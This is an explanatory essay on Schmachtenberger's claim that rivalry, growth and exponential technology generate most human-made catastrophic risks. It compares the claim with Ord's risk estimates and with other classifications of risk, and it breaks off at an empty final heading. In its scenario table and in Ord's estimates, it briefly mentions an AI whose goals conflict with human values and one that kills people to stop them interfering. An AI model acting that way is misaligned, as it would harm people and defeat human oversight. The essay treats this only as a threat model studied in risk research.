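# Generator functions of existential risk in Daniel Schmachtenberger's metacrisis analysis

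## Catastrophic risk, multipolar traps and the idea of a common cause

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, argues that nuclear war, ecological collapse, engineered pandemics and dangerous artificial intelligence come from a few shared causes, which he calls generator functions. If he is right, preventing any one of these disasters would delay catastrophe only briefly, because the same causes would produce another.

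Schmachtenberger usually lists three common causes: rivalry, growth that consumes what it depends on, and exponentially more powerful technology. He calls the crises and these causes together the metacrisis. Several of the ideas he builds on come from economics, game theory and the study of human extinction.

### Schmachtenberger and his texts

Schmachtenberger helped to found the Consilience Project, an online publication. Jim Rutt, who interviewed him on The Jim Rutt Show when the publication launched, described it as part journalism and part education. The project's *About the Project* lists him under "project strategy". Its publisher is the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit that aims to prevent civilisational risks and improve social coordination. He founded both the project and the institute with Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, according to *Metacrisis*, an overview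 of the term's history in the newsletter The Wider Angle. He also co-founded Neurohacker Collective, a supplements company.

Most of Schmachtenberger's argument exists as talks and interviews, which makes it hard to hold him to an exact wording. One of the more detailed statements is an earlier conversation with Rutt, but The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7* is a rough text that neither man revised. The Consilience Project credits every article to its staff collectively, and the institute takes responsibility for the views in them, so the articles give the institute's position and may not use Schmachtenberger's own phrasing.

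### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, such as the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition that goes back to a 2002 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A collapse from which nobody could ever rebuild would be such a loss, as would a worldwide tyranny that never ended.

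Existential catastrophes differ from other global catastrophes in that humanity cannot recover from them. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. Schmachtenberger makes his claim about both kinds of risk, but evidence for one does not automatically apply to the other, because a cause may well make global disasters more frequent without making any of them impossible to recover from.

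He has also stated the claim with two scopes. He told Rutt that all catastrophic and existential risks result from common generator functions. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short statement on his website, Civilization Emerging, limits the claim to human-induced risks, which leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes. The narrower version is the one worth discussing, because rivalry between states might explain a failure to build defences against an asteroid but not the asteroid itself.

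No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check a theory of what causes one against past cases. Schmachtenberger points to the collapse of earlier, local civilisations, but otherwise argues from incentives. His argument from incentives rests on two ideas, the externality and the multipolar trap.

### Externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. A standard example is chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, because their makers kept the revenue while the whole world bore the damage. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) reports that DuPont, the main producer, resisted acknowledging the problem for decades, although the gases brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. By this account, the company accepted a transition only after patenting substitutes that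 the ban on the gases did not cover.

The institute uses the word "externality" more broadly than most economists would. It counts the warming effect of the substitute gases against the ban, and the "anti-woke" backlash against the social justice movement. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) applies the same idea more generally, arguing that the usual view of progress ignores or plays down its side effects. This is partly right, because a remedy can do harm that its designers never measured. But externalities include benefits as well as costs, and remote benefits are as hard to trace as remote costs. The examples in *Reality Check* are mostly costs, which biases it towards its conclusion that attempts to improve the world often leave it worse off.

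### Multipolar traps

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each party gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. This can happen even when no one is malicious or stupid.

Suppose ten firms share a lake. A firm that pollutes saves 3 by not treating its waste, but its pollution costs each of the ten firms 1, including itself. If only one firm pollutes, it gains 3 − 1 = 2 and the other nine lose 1 each. If all ten pollute, each saves 3 but loses 10 from the combined pollution, for a net result of 3 − 10 = −7.

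| Firms polluting | Result for each polluter | Result for each clean firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 |
| 10 | −7 | – |

Once four or more firms pollute, even the polluters do worse than they would if the lake were clean. Yet each firm is always 2 better off polluting, whatever the others do. If all ten pollute and one installs a treatment plant, for example, that firm drops from −7 to −9.

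The general condition is easy to write down. Let *b* be the private gain from the harmful act, *c* the cost it imposes on each party, and *n* the number of parties. Acting changes a party's own result by *b* − *c*, whatever the others do. If everyone acts, each ends with *b* − *nc*. There is a trap when the first quantity is positive and the second negative:

*c* < *b* < *nc*

The private gain exceeds one's own share of the cost but is less than the total cost. In the lake example, the gain is 3, each firm's share of the cost is 1, and the total cost is 10. If the gain were below 1, a firm would lose by polluting, so self-interested firms would keep the water clean. If it were above 10, every firm would come out ahead even if they all polluted, so there would be no trap.

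Spreading the same harm over more parties is enough to create a trap. If only two firms shared the lake and the total damage from one polluter were still 10, each firm would bear 5 of the damage it caused. That is more than the 3 it would earn by polluting, so neither would pollute.

A fine of more than 2 per polluter would reverse the incentive, as would a binding agreement with a penalty of that size. Both need someone with the power to enforce them. A lake usually falls under a government that can do this, but rival states have no comparable authority above them, and Schmachtenberger's examples often involve such states. The calculation also covers the incentive in only a single round. People who meet repeatedly can monitor, bargain with and punish one another, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that solved problems of this kind.

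The psychiatrist Scott Alexander popularised the term "multipolar trap" in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. One of its examples is also set on a lake, with a thousand fish farms. Disconnecting a filter saves a farm $300 a month, but it costs that farm $1 in lost productivity and all the farms together $1,000, so the condition above holds by a wide margin. Alexander argued that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold such traps in check, and that technological change weakens these restraints.

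Alexander's version has a second mechanism. In every row of the table that has both kinds of firm, a polluter is 3 ahead of a clean firm. Over many rounds the clean firms fall behind, and competitors may buy them up or drive them out of business. As they disappear, polluting spreads, even if most of the original owners had scruples. The overview *Metacrisis* applies this to AI companies, arguing that a developer with a culture of careful safety governance would probably lose market share to one that moved faster. Whether it would depends on how much customers and governments reward care, and the overview assumes they reward it little.

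### The word "metacrisis"

The idea that the world's problems form one system dates back to at least 1970, when the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business leaders, wrote of a "meta-system of problems" that no one could solve piece by piece. The word "metacrisis" was rare before 2010, and the few writers who used it generally meant something narrower, such as a political stalemate in the Middle East.

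David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw gave the term "meta-crisis" a global sense in 2011. They argued that the financial, energy and climate crises had a common origin in the way society organises innovation, and they called that origin a "social meta-crisis". *The Innovation Society, Sustainability, and ICT*, the University of Lausanne's page on a research project that began the same year, describes the mechanism. New products change how people organise their lives, those changes create new needs, and the needs call for further products. Each cycle brings the effects people wanted, but also unplanned disruption to society and the environment. In *Complexity Perspectives in Innovation and Social Change* (2011), van der Leeuw argued that innovation caused the threat to sustainability but that a sustainable society needs more of it, so he proposed innovating differently.

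The word "metacrisis" also has a more philosophical source. *Metatheory for the Twenty-First Century* (Bhaskar, Esbjörn-Hargens, Hedlund and colleagues, 2015) brought together critical realism, a philosophy of science that looks for the real mechanisms beneath observable events, and integral theory, which tries to fit psychological, cultural, biological and social perspectives into one scheme. In the book's introduction, part of which appears in P2P Foundation's *Meta-Crisis*, the editors use the word for the world's crises together with the ways people interpret and respond to them. They conclude that technology alone cannot solve the metacrisis. The word has since caught on in a loose network of online communities, as Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin report in *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Meta-Crisis* (2025). Hedlund, who also co-edited the 2015 book, is describing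 a history he took part in.

Stein wrote a chapter for that book and later worked closely with Schmachtenberger, which is probably how the term reached him. The 2015 editors had stressed meaning and worldview, but Schmachtenberger emphasised incentives and multipolar traps because he thought changes in culture or education would achieve little if competition penalised the people who adopted them. The Consilience Project now defines the metacrisis as the interconnected problems of global civilisation and the underlying dynamics that cause them.

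A polycrisis, by contrast, is a set of crises that interact to cause more harm than the sum of their separate harms, and it need not have a root cause.

Writers use the terms inconsistently. Nørgaard and colleagues concede that some writers treat the two words as synonyms. Jonathan Rowson, who co-founded the research group Perspectiva, complains in its *Tasting the Pickle* that people have often used "meta-crisis" too loosely.

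### What a generator function is

The phrase "generator function" sounds like the mathematical term "generating function", which refers to a compact way of storing a sequence of numbers as the coefficients of a power series. For example, 1/(1 − *x*) expands to 1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + …, so it represents the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, …. Anyone who has the function can work out every term exactly.

Schmachtenberger uses "generator function" loosely, to mean an underlying cause that keeps producing new catastrophic risks. Nobody can expand "rivalry", for example, into a list of coming disasters with dates or probabilities. He told Rutt that one could find such a cause by taking several different harms, asking why each one happens, setting aside the reasons peculiar to each case, and seeing which remain in all of them. His example was perverse incentive. People can make money from farmed birds but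 not from wild ones, so farms replace habitat. Similarly, a for-profit arms industry earns more from war than from peace. He compared a strong incentive of this kind to an ecological niche, because if one actor declines to fill it, another will.

Calling something a generator function of existential risk involves two separate claims. The first is that it is a cause of every major risk. To count as a cause, it has to push towards disaster, so that weakening it would lower every one of those risks. Being present in every case is not enough. An engineered pandemic and a runaway AI would both require electricity, but no one would call electricity the cause of either.

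The other claim is that the common cause produces new risks in place of the ones people remove. The Civilization Research Institute gives Cold War arms control as an example. Agreements limited the number of warheads, and the superpowers competed instead to build missiles that were faster, more accurate and harder to stop. The institute contrasts this with the campaign against Guinea worm disease, which it regards as a real success. No industry profited from the parasite, so no one had a reason to resist the campaign. Both cases fit the theory, but the institute chose them, and Guinea worm never threatened civilisation. They therefore illustrate what replacement would look like but don't show how often it happens.

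## Schmachtenberger's case that a few causes produce every major risk

Schmachtenberger thinks tools have changed competition in a way that will cause new risks to replace the ones people remove. He explained this at length on The Jim Rutt Show, and again in October 2022 in a conversation with Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification. His essay published on Civilization Emerging, which Cooper (2019), in *Rise of the Emergentsia*, dates to June 2018, gives the conclusions in a few paragraphs but omits most of the reasoning.

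### Tools and the balance between rivals

Schmachtenberger argues that rivals in nature stay roughly matched. If a mutation makes some lions slightly faster, they catch more of the slower gazelles. The faster gazelles survive to breed, so the next generation is faster too. Mutations are mostly small and arise at similar rates in both species, so neither gets far ahead for long. Such competition can continue for millions of years without wrecking the savannah.

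Tools sped up the contest. A chimpanzee can try several rocks and keep the one that cuts best. Early humans worked out what makes a rock sharp, so they could make one sharper than any they had found and then fix it to a shaft. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that birds' nests are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago. People, by contrast, constantly redesign their tools and pass on the improvements through language. He counts language itself as a technology, along with the laws and hierarchies that let large groups act together.

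Ideas change faster than genes, so human hunters improved faster than their prey could adapt. Schmachtenberger compares this to a lion that suddenly becomes a thousand times faster, eats all the gazelles and then dies out. Humans postponed that outcome by moving elsewhere when they had overhunted a place. Unlike polar bears, which cannot live on the savannah, people with clothes and spears could become the top predator almost anywhere.

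Tools also made some people far more powerful than others. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that the strongest lion is perhaps twice as strong as a typical one, while a president's power to kill may be billions of times that of an ordinary citizen. He fears that small groups will soon have similar reach. A body can usually contain a cancer cell because the cell affects only its neighbours, but it could not contain one that broadcast its defect to every other cell at once.

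This is a simplified picture of evolution, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. But the argument depends only on a difference in speed, and cod cannot evolve as fast as people improve fishing nets. One objection is that people can also agree on a fishing quota faster than cod can evolve. Schmachtenberger accepts that the ability that produced tools could let humans see the danger and change course, but he thinks rivalry stops them.

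### Copying and the ratchet

Schmachtenberger calls a game rivalrous if one group can get ahead at the expense of another group or of something they share. The players may be individuals, companies or countries. When one of them wins with a new tool, the others study, copy and improve it, so anyone who wants to stay ahead has to keep inventing.

Copying restores the balance between the rivals, but at a higher level of power. Two fishing fleets that both adopt mile-long drift nets are as evenly matched as they were with hand lines. The fish have no way to match the fleets' added power, so all of it falls on them. Civilians caught between two armies are in much the same position.

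A group also cannot escape by refusing to take part. Schmachtenberger gives the example of a tribe that thinks it wrong to yoke an animal to a plough and beat it all day. A neighbouring tribe that ploughs grows more food, has more children and wins the next war. The values that go with the plough therefore spread, whether or not they make anyone happier. This is the selection effect Alexander described, applied to whole cultures.

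Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* takes a more hopeful view of history, in which people form ever larger groups whose members gain by cooperating. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that this is partly true, but he thinks that conflict between groups did much to select for cooperation within them, and that the cooperators gained largely by extracting more from nature. On the podcast Future Thinkers he said that tribes became kingdoms, nation states and finally trading blocs because each had to compete with larger teams.

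Schmachtenberger's definition of rivalry shifts. He described it to Rutt as games in which a win can come at someone else's expense. On Future Thinkers he argued that win-lose games necessarily cause harm, directly to the losers and indirectly through pollution, the extraction of scarce resources and disinformation. Two companies competing to make a better bicycle fit the first definition, and their customers probably benefit. If rivalry only makes harm possible, rules might prevent the harm without ending the rivalry. Schmachtenberger needs the second, stronger definition to conclude that rivalry itself must end, and he rejected Rutt's suggestion that better regulation could be enough.

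### Growing harm in a finite world

If technology multiplies the harm that rivalry does and keeps improving exponentially, the harm will eventually exceed what the world can absorb. War and deforestation are thousands of years old, and Schmachtenberger sees the newest weapons as more powerful versions of catapults and cannons. But people may not survive these harms on a large scale, even though they survived them on a small one.

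Suppose the world can repair 100 units of damage a year, people currently cause 1 unit, and the damage doubles every ten years. It will pass 100 after about 66 years. Doubling the capacity for repair would postpone that moment by only ten years, and so would halving the present damage. In general, if the damage starts at *h* and doubles every *d* years, it reaches the repair capacity *R* after

*d* × log₂(*R*/*h*) years.

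A one-off improvement changes *R* or *h*, and the logarithm shrinks its effect. Slowing the growth in harm works better, because doubling *d* doubles the time available. Schmachtenberger wants to stop that growth altogether.

The calculation depends on harm growing as fast as power while the capacity for repair stays constant. If repair capacity also doubled every ten years, the damage would remain at 1 per cent of it indefinitely. More powerful technology might also do less harm per use. The calculation shows only what would follow if harm grew without limit, and Schmachtenberger relies on the ratchet to show that the growth would continue.

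Another of his arguments does not depend on damage building up. If people keep using power for good and ill in about the same proportions as they always have, the worst decisions will eventually become fatal as the power behind each decision grows, even if the average decision is kind. He thinks decisions are also getting worse, because rivals gain by hiding what they know and misleading one another, and information technology has made both much easier.

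Schmachtenberger cites the Maya, Mesopotamia and Rome as historical support, believing that they largely destroyed themselves through war and environmental damage. Those collapses were local, whereas supply chains and modern weapons now connect the world. The record is less clear than he suggests. Cooper, who admires Schmachtenberger, points out that evidence implicating European colonists challenges one standard example, Jared Diamond's account of how Easter Island ran out of resources. Rome's fall also left millions of people alive, so it is a precedent for catastrophe but not for extinction.

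### Fragile systems and the demand for growth

Schmachtenberger thinks civilisation could also destroy itself without anyone fighting, through what people build and how fast they build it. He distinguishes complex systems, which evolved and can repair themselves, as a forest does after a fire, from complicated systems such as houses, which people make and have to repair. As people everywhere cut down trees to build houses, they leave less and less self-repairing nature to support more and more things that break.

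In the 2018 essay, he blames open loops for the damage to nature. People extract materials, depleting the source, and then discard them as waste that accumulates elsewhere. A closed loop would reuse the waste, as a forest does when fallen leaves feed the soil.

A house cannot repair itself, but its owner can repair it, and a city that includes its builders repairs itself quite well. Schmachtenberger's best reply is that repairs now depend on distant suppliers. He noted that even the laptops he and Hagens were talking on needed a global supply chain, so a war or embargo on the other side of the world could interrupt both production and repair. People could reduce this weakness with stockpiles and alternative suppliers, without inventing laptops that repair themselves.

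Economic growth keeps turning more of nature into built things, and Schmachtenberger traces part of the pressure for growth to interest. Lenders expect to get back more than they lent, and because interest compounds, the amount of money has to grow exponentially. Unless goods and services grow with it, the money loses value. At 3 per cent a year, an economy would double about every 23 years and be 19 times larger after a century. Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure, because a country that chose to grow more slowly would lose military and trading power relative to the others.

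He doubts that efficiency can solve the problem. When a machine does the same work with 20 per cent less energy, the work becomes cheaper and people find new uses for it. If the amount of work grows by more than 25 per cent, total energy use rises, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The extra work uses up some of the energy saved, which is known as the rebound effect. When it uses more energy than was saved, economists call the result the Jevons paradox.

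The Civilization Research Institute treats the Jevons paradox as an established rule of market economies and argues that any graph of resource use over time confirms it. But populations and incomes have risen along with resource use, and such a graph cannot show how much of the increase came from efficiency gains.

Schmachtenberger told Hagens that there is a limit to how far growth can shift to products that need few materials, such as software, because people have limited hours to watch or use them. Beyond that limit, he argued, software mostly makes it cheaper to extract and process materials, which leads back to the rebound effect.

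### Breaking, building and narrow solutions

In the Rutt interview, Schmachtenberger added that breaking things is easier than building them, and related this to the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of ordered things to become disordered. A house that took a year to build can burn down in an hour. As powerful tools become cheaper, more people will be able to do large-scale damage. His examples include drones and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

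Schmachtenberger then turned to accidental damage. People tend to define a problem narrowly and then solve it with something powerful that also affects much else. The plough relieved local famines but contributed to the spread of deserts. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure but brought climate change, oil spills and wars over oil. By 2022 he was calling this habit "one of the deepest generator functions" of humanity's problems.

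Part of the difficulty is that inventing something takes far less work than checking all its effects. A manufacturer can test one new chemical by itself fairly cheaply, but 20 chemicals in a river can occur in more than a million combinations. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that the difficulty of invention grows only polynomially, or fairly manageably, with the size of the problem, while safety analysis is NP-hard. In computer science, that label means a problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. He did not derive this, and nobody has defined "all the effects of a technology" precisely enough for the label to apply, so the claim works as an analogy rather than a mathematical result.

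Competition discourages even the checking that is possible, as in the earlier example of AI companies. Limited liability also often protects less careful companies from paying for the harm they cause.

Rutt replied that if nobody can predict the effects of a change, it would seem that people should never do anything. This is a serious problem for Schmachtenberger, because redesigning civilisation would be the largest intervention, with side effects at least as hard to foresee. Schmachtenberger answered that people need wisdom in proportion to their power, and admitted that nobody knows how to bring that about.

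His examples, like the institute's, focus on harm. He did not weigh the deserts that ploughing caused against the famines it prevented, though he acknowledged to Hagens that nobody wants to return to a world without painkillers.

### How the list of causes has changed

Schmachtenberger's list of causes has varied. The familiar trio of rivalry, consumption of the substrate and exponential technology appears mainly in summaries. The clearest is Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), notes that the nonprofit published with its podcast interview. The notes attribute the trio to him, so he may well have used it in the conversation, but the wording is the host's. Later summaries, such as one at Kosmic Garden, repeat the trio without citing him directly.

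Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, an undated page on the same site as the 2018 essay, gives examples of the causes rather than a full list. The institute's 2025 paper lists more causes but does not use the term "generator functions" for them.

| Version | Causes | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization Emerging, 2018 essay | Rivalry multiplied by exponential technology; complicated systems that consume complex ones | All human-induced catastrophic and existential risks |
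| The Jim Rutt Show | The same two, plus the ease of breaking things | All catastrophic and existential risks |
| Civilization Emerging, undated page | Examples only: perverse incentives; broken feedback loops; win-lose games multiplied by exponential technology; short-term incentives | "[Almost] all" catastrophic risks |
| Center for Humane Technology, 2021 | Rivalry; consumption of the substrate; exponential technology | Many of today's problems |
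| Civilization Research Institute, 2025 | Perverse incentives; exponential finance and technology; multipolar traps; leaders' personality traits; conformity | All current core existential issues |

The most important difference is the role of technology. In the 2018 essay and the Rutt interview, technology multiplies the harm from rivalry. If that is its only role, powerful technology is safe among people who have stopped competing. Schmachtenberger believes nobody can withdraw exponential technology, so in this version rivalry is the factor to change.

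The trio includes technology as a separate cause, so it can account for disasters that involve no rivals, such as a virus escaping from the only laboratory studying it. *Critical Factors* warns that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology may be able to reproduce themselves, so an accident with one of them could be existential. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) discuss AI both as an additional risk and as something that accelerates other risks.

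The institute's list omits the consumption of the substrate, although much of the paper is about environmental damage. It adds the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, which the institute considers unusually common among people in power. It also adds the conformity that the psychologists Stanley Milgram and Solomon Asch studied in experiments where people obeyed harmful orders or agreed with a group that was obviously wrong.

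The leaders' personalities look more like a product of rivalry than a separate cause. The institute describes these leaders as the winners of competitive games, and Schmachtenberger told Rutt that large hierarchies attract and reward sociopaths. He argued that in a tribe of about fifty people, lying and exploitation are too easy to detect to be worthwhile. Rutt objected that anthropologists find some sociopaths in practically every society. Both could be right, since sociopaths may exist in all societies but gain power only in some.

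Schmachtenberger has also suggested that a gap in ethics lies beneath the causes he lists, and that rivalry is one of its results. In the 2018 essay, he wrote that science has given people a sound theory of causation, and with it enormous power, but that they have no equally sound theory of choice to guide them in using it. They have fallen back on game theory, which is about how to win.

The number of causes therefore depends on how deeply he traces them and how finely he divides them, just as a doctor might attribute the same heart attack to a clot, a narrowed artery or decades of smoking. But "rivalry" and "perverse incentives" are so broad that someone could find an example of them after almost any disaster. None of these versions specifies what kind of risk would count against the theory.

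### Four separate claims

Schmachtenberger draws four conclusions from all this, and a reader could accept some of them without the others:

- The list of causes is complete.
- Collapse is certain while the causes remain.
- Fixing risks one at a time buys little time.
- Removing the causes is both necessary and sufficient for a civilisation to last.

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that one could prove that every risk results from the three causes, but that the proof would take longer than they had. Instead, he named some broad groups of risk, including environmental damage, large wars, runaway technologies and the collapse of power grids or economies. Such examples can make the claim plausible but cannot prove it, because it also covers technologies that nobody has invented yet.

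The word "[Almost]" in *Critical Factors* allows for exceptions, and the page lists several natural hazards, including volcanoes, near-Earth objects and solar storms. Civilization Emerging rates a repeat of the Carrington event, the solar storm of 1859, as almost certainly existential because of its effects on modern technology. That rating seems very high, but a storm that would have done little to a farming village in 1700 could now disable a power grid, so fragile systems would cause much of the harm even though the trigger was natural.

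In the 2018 essay, Schmachtenberger wrote that any civilisation that fails to address the causes "will inexorably self-terminate". This could be true even if his list of causes is incomplete, because rivalry alone could make collapse certain. But showing that rivalry is dangerous is far from enough to prove it, because a cause can make disaster more likely every year without making it certain, for instance if people keep finding ways to limit the damage. He also gives no date for the collapse, so continued survival could never refute the claim.

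Schmachtenberger thinks single fixes delay catastrophe only briefly because it is overdetermined, with several routes leading to it, so closing one leaves the others open. The length of the delay depends on how many routes there are and how quickly new ones appear. Removing one of ten equally likely dangers would lengthen the average wait for a catastrophe by a ninth. Removing a single danger that accounted for half the total risk would double the wait. Schmachtenberger gave Rutt no estimate of the number of routes or of how quickly new ones appear.

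He has made this claim less strongly elsewhere. *Critical Factors* allows that people could slow the risks one at a time with "radical investment". In 2022 he told Hagens that a good deal of "triage", his term for preventing immediate disasters, was necessary to gain time for deeper changes. Both statements are compatible with the view that the causes must eventually be removed, but they make individual fixes considerably more valuable than the stronger claim suggests.

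Schmachtenberger's claim that removing the causes is necessary and sufficient depends on two of his other claims. Removing them is necessary if collapse is otherwise certain, and sufficient if his list of causes is complete. If the list is incomplete, a civilisation could do everything he asks and still be in danger. He made a similar point about rivalry alone, telling Rutt that ending it would be necessary but not enough, because the other causes would remain.

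Two of the causes cannot be removed. Breaking things will always be easier than building them, and Schmachtenberger says exponential technology is here to stay. The most anyone can do is give people fewer reasons to cause damage, restrict their means of causing it, or build things that withstand it. He therefore concentrates on rivalry, which he wants to replace with "anti-rivalrous" arrangements, in which one person's gain also benefits others. Supermarket trolleys do not quite qualify, because one shopper's use of a trolley neither harms nor benefits the others. A shared music studio comes closer, since everyone gets better music when more people use it. He conceded to Rutt that nobody had yet adequately specified a whole civilisation that worked this way.

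## The view that each risk has its own causes

Most academic researchers who study existential risk examine each danger separately. An asteroid, an engineered virus and a runaway AI could all end civilisation, but their mechanisms and probabilities differ, and each calls for its own remedy. A telescope survey can find an asteroid decades before it hits, but it is no help against a virus. Someone who wants to reduce the total risk should therefore estimate and compare the dangers, then work where effort will do the most good. Attributing all the dangers to rivalry would be little help in making that choice.

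### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known comparison of this kind in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his combined estimate for all natural dangers, and he repeated his estimates for the main human-made dangers in a 2024 talk.

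| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| All risks, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

On Ord's figures, eliminating the risk from AI would cut the combined risk by more than half, from about 17 per cent to about 7 per cent. This counts against Schmachtenberger's argument that preventing one kind of catastrophe gains little because so many others remain possible. He could reply that new dangers would soon replace AI, and a list of present dangers cannot rule that out.

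Only the estimate for natural risks rests on a long record. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord argued that the record puts the natural risk below roughly 1 in 2,000 per century. Only survivors can do this calculation, which complicates the argument. Ord thinks it holds up, but he admits that some theories of how to reason about one's own survival would pose problems for it.

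People have had nuclear weapons for less than a century, so the same argument provides almost no evidence about human-made risks. Those estimates are Ord's judgements, and he warned in the book that any could easily be three times too high or low. He looked at climate models with up to 20°C of warming and still found large habitable areas. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change mostly reflects the possibility that the models have missed something. Scientists have missed important effects before. It took them almost forty years after the first atomic bomb to identify nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

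A low figure in the table also doesn't mean a disaster is unlikely. Ord puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption this century at about 1 in 200, but the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst projections. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less probable. He thought nuclear risk had risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals.

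He saw no clear trend in the risk from pandemics or AI. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, far faster than any earlier vaccine, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but the world's largest companies were now racing one another on AI. AI has changed a lot since that talk, so the 1 in 10 estimate is best read as a view from 2020.

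### Risk factors

Ord also measures influences that affect many dangers at once, which he calls risk factors. The idea comes from public health, where researchers count deaths by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks, but can also ask how many deaths there would be if nobody smoked. Ord similarly asks how much total existential risk would fall if a given influence disappeared.

His main example is war between great powers. He told 80,000 Hours that removing any chance of such a war this century might cut existential risk by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, far more than his direct estimate for nuclear war. He estimates that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, mainly because it strains governments and leaves them less able to solve other problems.

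Ord's method can make Schmachtenberger's claim more precise. If rivalry causes every major human-made risk, ending it should reduce all of them, and the method could be used to estimate by how much. Ord's estimate of a tenth is much less than Schmachtenberger's argument would suggest, but it covers only great-power war. Ord did not estimate the effect of rivalry as a whole, which would include competition between AI companies.

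Risk factors can overlap, so their contributions need not add up to 100 per cent. If a catastrophe could happen only when a war and a famine occurred at the same time, preventing either would remove all the risk, so each would score 100 per cent. Rivalry could therefore have a high score without being the only important cause.

Ord doubts that coincidences of independent catastrophes contribute much to existential risk. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only 1 time in 10,000. Combinations matter more if the events are correlated, which a common cause could bring about. If rivalry made war, pandemics and reckless AI development more likely at the same time, multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance of several happening together.

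He also worries that people might use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Almost any social improvement, such as better schools, probably reduces existential risk a little. If everyone worked on such broad improvements, neglected dangers like engineered pandemics might get even less attention.

### Shared weaknesses without a shared cause

Different dangers can also share a weak point. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), break each disaster into people's failure to prevent or limit it, how the damage spreads around the world, and the vital system it damages. In an asteroid strike, for instance, people fail to deflect the asteroid, the atmosphere spreads the dust, and the loss of sunlight destroys the food supply.

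An asteroid impact, a supervolcano and a nuclear war have no common cause, but each could destroy the food supply by blocking sunlight. Avin and colleagues suggest developing ways to produce food without sunlight, which would help against all three.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg classify extinction risks by how they get past three layers of defence. People can prevent a disaster from starting, respond before it becomes global, or survive it and rebuild. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply the scheme to five scenarios:

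| Scenario | How it starts | How it grows | How it reaches or defeats the last survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike and impact winter | Natural event | Global from the outset | Ruins their habitat |
| False alarm, nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | A few people trigger vast damage | Ruins their habitat |
| Local war that escalates to nuclear war and collapse | Conflict | A few people trigger vast damage | Removes their ability to recover |
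| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | Spreads from person to person | People carry it with them |
| AI learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering | Unforeseen danger | A sudden jump in ability | Hunts them deliberately |

Even nuclear war can start in different ways. Better warning systems might prevent a war that begins with a false alarm, but they would do little to stop a local war from escalating into a nuclear one.

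The probability of extinction from a given danger is the product of three probabilities:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. If these are 10, 50 and 2 per cent, *p* is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of these chances also halves *p*. If a new source of food halved *e* for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, it would halve the combined extinction risk from all three without making any of them less likely.

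None of this rules out a deeper cause. Avin and colleagues list bad incentives and unresolved political conflicts among the reasons prevention fails, and both closely resemble Schmachtenberger's causes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe some risks as coordination failures, in which people know about the harm but carry on because each of them gains. They add that even defences against natural dangers may be underfunded because everyone hopes someone else will pay.

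Still, the two schemes show that a similarity between disasters does not establish a common cause, because the similarity may lie in how they spread or whom they kill. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is best to tackle individual risks, groups of similar risks or underlying risk factors.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

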